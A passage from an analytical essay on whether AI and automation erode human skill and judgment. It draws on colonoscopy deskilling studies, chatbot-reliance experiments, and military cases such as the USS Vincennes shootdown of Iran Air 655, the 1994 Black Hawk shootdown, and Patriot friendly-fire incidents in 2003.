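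Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the doctors may instead have been hurried or tired, because the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have replaced screening examinations with others without working harder. But patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of all patients.

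The examinations done with AI raise the same doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier randomized trial had found that this AI raised detection by about a fifth, so the rate should have been around 34 percent if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed. Perhaps the doctors had become less careful even with the AI on, or the new patients were healthier, but we can't tell which from this study.

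Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, including a drop of about 12 points from 39.7 percent at one centre. Better doctors have more skill to lose, but Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good quarter also tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The trial's rates count examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

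| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days between AI days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal) |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the fall in the Polish doctors' performance may disappear once the AI is gone. That would make it more a change of habit than a loss of skill. Osmani likewise doubted that doctors with such long experience could lose a real skill in three months. A doctor who has started waiting for the AI to mark growths can go back to searching the whole screen. The distinction doesn't help the patients she examines before then, but a hospital can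 correct a habit much faster than it can rebuild a skill.

The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it, in which case removing it would reveal little about lost skill. Because there were only six of them, the confidence interval is also wide enough to include a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group had also gained well over a year of practice since the first phase, which could have hidden a loss. The trial had no comparison group of beginners who trained without AI, so it cannot show whether the inexperienced doctors would have learned more without it.

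*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years after it had installed AI in half of its examination units. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), critics at Oxford objected that the examinations without AI had found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. They suspect that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. The centre did not randomize patients, so more of those with serious disease may have gone to the rooms without AI. But if the critics are right, the harm occurred while the AI was on, and a test of unaided skill would miss it. A targeting cell could have the same problem if its software made analysts better at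 finding lorries and worse at noticing a command post.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. He also points out that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits rather than harm, so weak evidence of harm should not be reassuring. Together, the three studies make a short-term fall in unaided performance plausible, but they don't show that experienced doctors lose their skill permanently.

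### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Randomized experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, but so far they have been very short. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked people to solve fraction problems, gave some of those people a chatbot in a sidebar, and removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57 percent of those three problems, compared with 74 percent for the control group. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers excluded people who had solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by using the chatbot.

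A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the chatbot became available. Among the 585 people analysed, the gap was smaller, with chatbot users solving 71 percent of the problems and the control group 77 percent. Most of the gap came from people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them, although the groups had similar scores beforehand.

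Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the people who asked for answers probably did worse because they missed the practice that the control group got. They also skipped more of the final problems, so some of the loss was in willingness to try. The result is more relevant to a lieutenant who gets a finished answer each time he might have worked one out than to skill decay in experts.

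The order of work also seems to matter. *Borrowed or kept?* (2026) tested how well people reasoned without a chatbot 20 minutes after a writing task. Those told to adopt the chatbot's output during the task reasoned worse than people who had never used it, but those who had to commit to their own position before consulting it did not. Making an analyst record her own view first may therefore protect her skill as well as reduce over-reliance at the time.

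### Command intuition

Emelia Probasco of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, has extended the question from the Army's 20-person Maven cell, which she studied in the research discussed earlier, to the armed forces as a whole. Her Foreign Affairs essay, *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), examines how AI could affect military decision-making and human judgment as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training. Training matters because officers who learn with AI from the start may never form the skills that today's officers risk losing.

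Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, start from *coup d'œil*, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. Clausewitz thought this ability was partly a gift, but that commanders also develop it through education, experience and repeated judgment under uncertainty. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that if software takes over such judgments, commanders will have fewer chances to develop or keep the ability. They add that commanders who all use similar models may come to miss the same surprises.

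The argument's claim that intuition needs practice fits what Bainbridge wrote about operators. Whether software reduces that practice, as the argument also claims, depends on how a headquarters uses it. A staff that once had time to develop one plan might now compare five, which would give its commander more practice in choosing between plans but the staff less practice in making them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's case is theoretical, and it would take evidence to establish which kind of practice builds *coup d'œil*.

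Intuition also needs feedback. A commander who approves many strikes but rarely learns who was in the building can become more confident without gaining better judgment. Where practice lacked feedback, losing some of it may harm judgment less than proponents of the skill-loss argument assume.

Hoffman (2026), in *AI and Critical Thinking*, expects the damage to start before officers join. He warns that if students use generative AI heavily, the forces may commission officers with "flabby thinking". This forecast is based partly on teachers' complaints and on studies of civilians. He also cites professors of military education who found that the American system was already falling short of its goals for critical thinking, which makes it harder to know what future officers would be losing.

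No one seems to have published a before-and-after measurement of staff officers' unaided judgment. An army could make one fairly cheaply. It could have several headquarters solve one planning problem by hand before they receive the software and another of equal difficulty a year later, with graders marking both without knowing which came first. Headquarters still waiting for the software would serve as the comparison group, so the army would have to start before every headquarters has it.

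### Moral reasoning in Israeli intelligence

The anthropologist Sophia Goodfriend makes a stronger claim about soldiers who have already fought with such systems. In *Israel, AI, and the Military*, a conference paper that draws on interviews with veterans of Israeli intelligence units, she argues that AI corrodes soldiers' capacity for ethical decision-making and moral reasoning. The people who coordinated airstrikes in Gaza encountered the battlefield through keyword searches and machine-translated transcripts, which kept them at a distance from the violence. She calls the result "de-skilling".

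Interviews are probably the best available way to learn what this work was like, but they can't measure how well the veterans reasoned about killing before they used the software. Veterans who agree to talk may be more troubled than those who refuse, and they describe the past knowing how the war went. Much else was also different for them once they used the software, because the October 7 attack had happened and both their orders and the number of civilian deaths their commanders would accept had changed.

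Losing the capacity for moral reasoning is also different from having no occasion to use it. An analyst who reads a transcript of a call doesn't hear a child in the background. If somebody played her the recording, she might respond as she would have years ago. In that case the software has changed what she notices, and the army could partly undo the harm by changing what it shows her. If she hears the child and no longer cares, no change of interface will restore her concern, although the war may have caused the loss as much as the software did.

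### Skills nobody needs any more

Some skills are worth losing. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with reliable AI may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it with what happened after calculators and autopilots arrived. Perry World House gives a military example. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, because the computer handles the take-off better and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

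Whether a force can let a skill lapse depends on what happens when the machine fails. Bainbridge thought that if an emergency leaves no time for a person to act, the response must be automatic, and keeping up manual skill for it would be pointless. Targeting usually leaves more time, but an enemy can choose the worst moment to jam a network or disguise launchers in a way the software has never seen. Disguise is more dangerous because the screen looks normal, and an analyst who can't recognize launchers unaided will struggle to notice that the software is missing them.

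Van de Sande and colleagues add that reallocation becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need without AI. This blames the institution, as defenders of the exposure claim tend to do. But when people lose an ability because of the software, the weakness is new, so the loss fits the degradation claim even if better management would have prevented it.

Peacetime officers are a harder case, because many of them have had little practice to lose. An endoscopist may do hundreds of examinations a year, while a staff officer may take part in only a few large planning exercises. An officer who was never good at planning under pressure can't lose much skill through disuse. But because exercises are rare, each one matters more. If a captain gets four a year and software drafts the plan in three of them, she loses three quarters of the little planning practice she had.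 Simulations could instead give her far more practice than she gets now, if the software played the enemy and left the planning to her.

### Practising without the machine

Bainbridge's remedy was to have operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled "AI-off practice" for doctors, with separate records of how well they do with and without AI. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to keep an "analogue fallback" and to have others routinely challenge their reasoning.

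The Polish study casts doubt on this remedy. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47 percent) without it. Hardly any army would schedule that much unaided work. If the fall in detection was real, practice alone did not prevent it. In the Japanese centre, only half the units had AI, and the doctors' unaided detection did not fall, so the evidence conflicts.

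Whether people keep their skill may depend on feedback. A doctor who misses an adenoma on a day without AI usually doesn't find out, so she can practise a worse way of looking without knowing it. Running the AI on the recording afterwards could show her what she missed. Similarly, a targeting cell could work through old files by hand and then compare its answers with what later intelligence established. Bainbridge adds that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

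Regular practice at planning by hand would take little staff time in peacetime. If each member of a 20-person cell practised for four hours a month, the cell would use 960 working hours a year, roughly half of one full-time post. During a war, its commander would find those hours much harder to spare, and would see the least reason to spare them if the software rarely failed. But Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so seldom have to step in.

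## The case that the weaknesses came first

An officer can lose only a skill she once had. Those who think automation exposes existing weaknesses argue that commanders and their staffs misread evidence, trusted mistaken colleagues and lost track of their own forces long before software recommended targets. Their best-known example is a warship whose computers held accurate data while its crew reported something different.

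### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system, which connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Navy leaders had feared that the disaster would discredit Aegis, but Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that leaked findings blamed the system's operators.

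Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's memories with data tapes from the ship. Some of the most important data came from the airliner's transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code. Mode II codes are military, while Mode III codes are used by civilian aircraft but can also be sent by military ones.

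| | Aegis data | The ship's report later that day |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Altitude | 12,950 feet at firing, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots at firing | 445 knots |

The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. About three minutes later, the sailor responsible for identification saw a brief Mode II signal with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced a possible F-14. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, William Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. The aircraft did not answer the ship's warnings. When it was less than 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Between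 20 and 30 seconds after the first of those reports, Rogers decided to fire.

A Navy medical team suggested that the coordinator's mistake might be a case of "scenario fulfillment". Once he was sure the aircraft was an attacking F-14, he may have unconsciously distorted new information to fit. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the July 4 weekend, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark the year before. In the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, and 125 of them were Iranian military while only two were commercial. Any crew with that experience would expect a fighter, but the figures cover only aircraft that a ship had chosen to challenge. A control centre in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week that July.

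The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the false report without checking it. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, concluded that a quick look at the adviser's console would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser said he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them". His mistake was therefore trusting his colleagues too much rather than distrusting the computer. The West Point cadets, who followed human and machine advice at nearly the same rate, might have made the same mistake.

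Some of the ship's problems existed before that morning. Rogers had rearranged his team for the Gulf, giving the adviser much of the air-defence coordinator's role as well as radio communication with headquarters. The officer serving as coordinator had not finished qualifying. The ship had also deployed at short notice and missed two regional exercises. Fogarty considered its training adequate, but he recommended that future exercises include drones flying like airliners among hostile targets. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, a former captain of another Aegis cruiser said the Navy had prepared its sailors for a war with the Soviet Union, not for waters where possible attackers mixed with civilian traffic.

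Rogers's own decisions also helped create the crisis. The naval historian Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, describes him as particularly aggressive and recounts how he followed the gunboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after they fired near his helicopter. None of this required a computer, and it is good evidence that the ship had human and organisational weaknesses. Whether Aegis only revealed them depends on what information the system gave the crew and how it presented it.

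### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) states that Aegis worked correctly and "identified the aircraft in question as a civilian aircraft". But in the official report, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The system supplied a position, a speed, a climbing altitude and a transponder code, and someone had to interpret them.

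People entered the identities shown on the screens. An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", and another later tagged it as an F-14 on the large display. Anyone who then looked up saw a colleague's guess alongside accurate radar data.

The data suggested an airliner but didn't prove it, because Iranian military aircraft had used civilian codes and flown along commercial routes before. The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data, and Crist thought that the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the report was decisive. He wrote that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have faced an unidentified aircraft that was closing fast and ignoring warnings.

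If Crowe was right, the Vincennes shootdown is weaker evidence for the exposure claim than it first appears. The crew misread the data, but they might have shot down the airliner even if they had read it correctly, because they had too little time to rule out an attack.

### What the screens made easy to miss

A common reply is that Aegis gave the crew correct information in a form that made mistakes more likely. *Moths to the Flame*, a book about computer technology, argues that in naval control rooms the computer is usually right, but officers under the stress of battle will probably misread its badly designed displays.

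The false F-14 identification shows how this could happen. The sailor had selected the airliner on his screen just after take-off. The selection symbol moved with the aircraft, but the area from which his equipment read transponder codes did not. He had to move that area by hand, and he left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the Mode II signal, which unusual atmospheric conditions carried to the ship. He trusted a real reading from his equipment without realizing that it came from a different aircraft.

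The large displays that Rogers used showed the aircraft's position and speed, and that someone had tagged it as an F-14, but they could not show its altitude in real time. To see that it was climbing, he would have had to check a smaller readout. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large display and finding a way to make the listening area follow a selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. These recommendations suggest that the crew was not solely at fault.

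Cox gives a different explanation for the report of a descent. The airliner's track number was first 4474, then changed to 4131, the number that the nearby frigate USS Sides had given it. The computer reassigned 4474 to a distant American jet over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474, and the crew truthfully answered that it was descending at 450 knots.

The official report partly supports this. It records that during the last two minutes an operator briefly selected track 4474, which then belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew reported and well above the airliner's. But the released text does not mention Rogers's question, and Fogarty's team found that no other aircraft had shared track number 4131. The team suggested that the coordinator might instead have confused range with altitude.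 As an aircraft approaches, its range falls from 11 miles to 10 and then 9, and a listener could mistake those figures for thousands of feet.

Nobody has established which explanation is right, and more than one may be. *Multi-Agent Simulation* summarises later Navy research, which found that people in such control rooms confuse track numbers and cling to their first assessment of a threat. Clinging to a first impression is an old human weakness, but reusing a number that people are still using is a design choice that makes the weakness harder to catch. The case therefore fits the amplification claim at least as well as the exposure claim.

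### The frigate with simpler equipment

In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, the political scientist Rochlin (1990) treats the ship, its crew and its computers as one system, which failed because it produced the wrong result. He rejects the view that Aegis worked and the crew failed. He also objects to stress as an excuse, since a warship that works only when its crew is calm is useless in battle.

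Rochlin's strongest evidence is the crew of USS Sides, who had simpler equipment than the crew of USS Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft and decided it was no threat. He argues that the Sides crew was free to try different explanations of what they saw, whereas the Vincennes crew was working from a script in which the aircraft was a threat.

The comparison is weaker than he suggests. The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not flying straight at it. Rochlin and Cox both write that the Sides recognised an airliner, but the official report lists its captain's reasons for judging the aircraft not to be a threat as its path, the absence of radar signals, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The last reason would have been irrelevant if the captain had been certain that the aircraft was not an F-14. Two of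 his sailors did recognise it as a routine passenger flight, but the officer they said they had told did not remember hearing this.

Aegis may also have discouraged people outside the Vincennes from questioning the identification. Cox writes that David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who approved the engagement from his flagship, had no data link to check the identification, and the U.S. Department of Defense investigators listed his confidence in Aegis among his reasons for agreeing. This part of the failure did not exist before Aegis, because the system's sophistication gave both officers less reason to ask questions that might have helped.

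Rochlin thinks the shootdown might never have happened without Aegis. That depends on what would have taken the Aegis ship's place. An older cruiser in the same gunfight would probably have detected the airliner later and had even less time. But the Pentagon might not have sent an older cruiser. Crowe endorsed using an Aegis ship to counter Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles, and according to Cox, the Secretary of Defense approved the deployment although the head of the Navy objected. The investigators noted that American naval weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". When a ship can destroy an aircraft before anyone can identify it, the same human mistake can do more damage.

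### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

A better example of failure without automated advice came six years later. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down "Eagle Flight", two US Army Black Hawk helicopters carrying 26 people, over northern Iraq. The Air Power Development Centre's *Shoot Dont Shoot* (2021), an Australian air force book on avoiding catastrophic errors, opens with a dedication to those 26 people and to the dead of Flight 655.

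The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone. Their pilots queried the helicopters' transponders but did not get the reply they expected from friendly aircraft. They flew past to identify the helicopters by sight and mistook the Black Hawks for Soviet-made Iraqi Hinds. The crew of an American radar plane, which was supposed to control traffic in the zone, had been in contact with the helicopters earlier but did not warn the fighters. No software had proposed a target, and no incoming missile forced a quick decision.

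In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, attributes the shootdown to "practical drift", the slow separation of what people do from what the written rules require. Planners first write rules for a whole operation to keep its parts coordinated. Each unit then finds that some rules make little sense for its own daily work and adopts shortcuts. These cause no trouble as long as the units rarely depend on one another. When they suddenly have to, each still expects the others to be following the original rules.

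In Iraq, fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before other aircraft entered, but it had become accepted for Army helicopters to go in first. The helicopters also used a transponder code meant for flights outside the zone. Both practices seemed sensible to the Army crews, but the fighter pilots expected to be the first Americans in the zone that morning.

This strongly supports the premise that serious weaknesses exist without automated advice. Practical drift could also explain some mistakes that people blame on software. If a headquarters requires analysts to open the original imagery for each target, and they stop doing so because nothing ever goes wrong, their carelessness may have little to do with trust in machines.

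But software can affect how fast people drift. Suppose skipping a check causes a visible problem once in 20 cases. An analyst who handles 10 cases a day and skips the check will usually see a problem within a few days. If better software reduces the rate to once in 2,000 cases, she can go most of a year without seeing one, and by then her colleagues may have copied her. The tendency to drift predates the software, but in this example accurate software removes the warnings that used to limit it.

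### Vietnam, and generals watching drone video

In a letter published in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Comment and Discussion* (1998), a reader wrote that the Vincennes had plenty of information, and wondered whether it had "perhaps too much". In *Command in War* (1985), the Israeli historian Martin van Creveld had already described a similar problem in the Vietnam War, which he called an "information pathology". American headquarters tried to reduce uncertainty by collecting ever more data. The reports overwhelmed the communications system and the staffs who had to read them, and commanders often understood the war no better.

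He thought that an army facing uncertainty can either gather and process more information or organise itself so that its units need less, for instance by letting junior commanders act on what they can see. In his reading of military history, the second approach usually worked better. An army that chooses the first will probably use AI to seek even more information. The software may summarise 1,000 reports in a minute, but a headquarters that can't say what it needs to know may respond by asking for 10,000.

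Van Creveld also described company commanders fighting on the ground while their battalion, brigade and division commanders circled above in helicopters, one higher than the next, each able to watch and interfere. Rochlin cites van Creveld's work when he writes that faster communications produced a new class of "over-control" failures in Vietnam. But Rochlin also points out that Hitler increasingly tried to direct the front in person, and that Allied commanders felt the same temptation. The wish to interfere existed before helicopters made it far easier to act on.

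Live drone video revived this dispute. In *Wired for War* (2009), Peter Singer describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching footage from a Predator drone and personally chose the size of the bomb. Singer calls such officers "tactical generals" and worries that they do their subordinates' jobs while neglecting their own. One can answer that the general already liked detail, and that a commander who trusted his subordinates would have turned off the video.

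Both could be right. If only habitual meddlers watched the video, it would mainly have helped them do what they already liked doing. If officers who used to delegate began to intervene once they had a screen, the video would have changed how they commanded. An army could find out by comparing the same commanders on operations with and without a feed, but stories about individual generals can't show which explanation is right. Watching can also be justified, since a general who will answer for civilian deaths has a good reason to look before approving a strike and may notice something that a hurried subordinate missed.

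### Human planners at Nellis

In Vietnam, people overloaded themselves with information. The 2025 planning sprint at Nellis Air Force Base seems to show that people may plan badly even when the problem is manageable. Human planners took far longer than the AI system, and evaluators rated 48 percent of the human plans viable, compared with 97 percent of the AI system's. The comparison revealed this weakness without anyone misusing the software.

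If half of all hurried human plans fail to account for fuel or available aircraft, some of the mistakes in AI-assisted plans would have happened without the AI.

The sprint is weaker evidence of how large the human weakness is. Preparing the data is a large part of planning, but the software's time excludes it because the vendor had done it beforehand. A fair comparison would give the human planners the same prepared data or add the preparation time to the software's time.

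A staff that has drafted several plans must also choose among them. If it drafts three, and each independently has a 48 percent chance of being viable, at least one will be viable about 86 percent of the time. Success then depends on recognising a viable plan, which is closer to what judgment means here than drafting is. The sprint's headline figures do not measure that ability, though experienced operators still had to find hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the software's options unworkable.

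The figures also come from people and software working separately, so they can't show whether officers who receive machine-made plans become better or worse at spotting a bad one. War on the Rocks suggests they may become worse, because checking a polished plan under time pressure is a different task from building one.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay try to explain why some organisations gain from AI while others get into trouble. They treat AI as a tool for prediction, which uses existing data to estimate something unknown, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. AI does not decide which mistakes matter most. That takes judgment, by which they mainly mean deciding what to value. As prediction becomes easier, the things used with it, such as judgment, become more valuable, much as cheap printers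 increase the demand for ink.

Software can estimate the probability *p* that a vehicle is a launcher, but people have to set *B*, the benefit of destroying a real launcher, and *C*, the harm of destroying an innocent vehicle. A strike is worthwhile only if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means that *p* must be greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If the harm is nine times the benefit, *p* must be above 90 percent. If a careless headquarters treats the two as equal, anything above 50 percent is enough.

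Now suppose that a careless headquarters faces vehicles that each have a 60 percent chance of being launchers. If its staff can assess 20 of them, it will approve all 20 and hit about 8 vehicles that are not launchers. With software that can assess 1,000, the same headquarters will hit about 400. A headquarters with the stricter rule would strike no vehicles in either case. The careless headquarters already had poor judgment, and the software multiplied the resulting harm by 50.

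In their longer article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by the quality of the data and by how clearly people can say what they want.

| | Clear judgment | Difficult judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Automate the decision | People and machines work together |
| Poor data | Automation is premature | Leave the decision to people |

Scheduling aircraft maintenance might belong in the first cell, because the records are plentiful and everyone agrees that the aircraft should fly. Automating the choice of targets in an unfamiliar city is premature if the data are poor, though the task may look similar to a headquarters that has set a clear rule for striking. Goldfarb and Lindsay think well-defined problems with plentiful, reliable data are rare in war. They also expect enemies to change the problem once an AI system has learned to solve it.

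Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory suggests that weak institutions benefit least from AI, or are harmed by it. China seems to expect otherwise. According to War on the Rocks, Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision support partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. That could work for officers who are bad at estimating fuel consumption, but the theory implies it would not help officers who can't say which risks are worth taking.

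Lindsay developed the institutional side of the argument in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Texas National Security Review, winter 2023–24). Commercial AI works well partly because stable institutions give it standard records, shared rules and fairly cooperative users. War disrupts all of these. He therefore expects military AI to do best in the more orderly, bureaucratic parts of an armed force. A system that works well in a supply depot could fail at the front even if its code and its users' competence stayed the same.

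One brigade's experience is consistent with this theory. In an article for the Modern War Institute, three officers of the 101st Airborne Division describe how their brigade used AI during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The tools helped the staff produce three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, but their output included made-up names for control measures, wrong unit designations and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught such errors because they refused to treat the output as checked. The officers credit "training and discipline, not luck", and argue that a brigade without named checkers and control over document versions would be better off not using AI.

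The officers were assessing their own brigade and could list only the errors that somebody noticed. Still, their conclusion goes beyond the claim that automation exposes existing weaknesses. If an undisciplined brigade is worse off with AI than without it, the software does more than reveal the lack of discipline.

Inexperience can have a similar effect with other technologies. Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote the opinion article in The Insider, ran wargames in which players on the brink of nuclear war received a cyber weapon that might disable the enemy's nuclear command system. They were told that its effects were uncertain, but many relied on it anyway, and those with little nuclear expertise were more inclined to use it. Schneider concludes that the danger lies in how people use machines, but her result also shows that the technology contributes to the danger, since the players could not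 have misused the weapon without having it.

### What old failures can prove

The Black Hawk shootdown proves that armed forces can make terrible mistakes without automated advice, but we can't infer from it whether such advice makes those mistakes more or less common. Similarly, people got lung cancer before anyone smoked cigarettes, so smoking isn't necessary for the disease, but we can't infer from this how many cases smoking adds.

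To tell whether software causes more wrongful strikes, we need to compare error rates before and after its adoption. Suppose a force wrongly strikes 4 targets a year before it adopts software and 6 a year afterwards, with the same total number of strikes and similar conditions. Investigators may find an old weakness behind all 6, such as an outdated file or a tired reviewer, but the software would still account for the 2 extra wrongful strikes. If the number instead fell from 4 to 3, the software would have prevented one wrongful strike a year, even if it contributed to each of the remaining 3. Famous disasters are a poor source of such rates because there are no official reports on the thousands of airliners that warships correctly left alone.

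The historical record is more useful against a stronger version of the degradation claim, which assumes that people would decide carefully without the software. Snook's pilots had no recommendation to defer to, and they still saw what they expected to see. Anyone who proposes removing a system has to show that the people who take over its work will do better, and the planners at Nellis are a reason to doubt that they always will.

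Commanders who already know that their reviewers are overworked and their files are out of date can predict what will happen when software sends those reviewers ten times as many targets. Defenders of military software sometimes use the record of such weaknesses to excuse it, but the older and better known a weakness is, the harder it is to call the result a surprise. An army that believes the exposure claim should therefore look for these weaknesses and correct them before it installs the software.

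## Similar machines in different organisations

Different organisations often install similar machines, which allows a rough test of the rival claims. If automation alone degrades judgment, similar machines should do similar harm everywhere, whereas if it only exposes existing weaknesses, a sound organisation should come to no harm. The US Army and the US Navy both have air-defence systems that can fire without an operator's approval, and both have shot down friendly aircraft with them, although their crews worked under very different rules.

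### A British Tornado

The Army's Patriot system combines a radar, missile launchers and a computer that classifies objects in the sky, largely by how they fly. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

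Early on March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They queried its identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder and got no reply. They launched a missile in self-defence, killing both airmen.

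The ministry's board of inquiry found many contributing faults. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that its crew could not see. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

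The board thought the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The board also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited for its path to change. If the board is right about the time, the crew had some control and did not use it, but if Hawley is right, they had very little. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

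Human approval of the launch did not save the Tornado. But the Patriot crew had done what the Army taught them, which in the board's words was to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command also concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

### An American F/A-18

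Commanders now wanted a second check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone readied a launcher.

On April 2, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

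The new safeguard had turned a preparatory order into the decision to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Being better at telling missiles from aircraft might not have helped him, because he thought the decision to fire was still to come.

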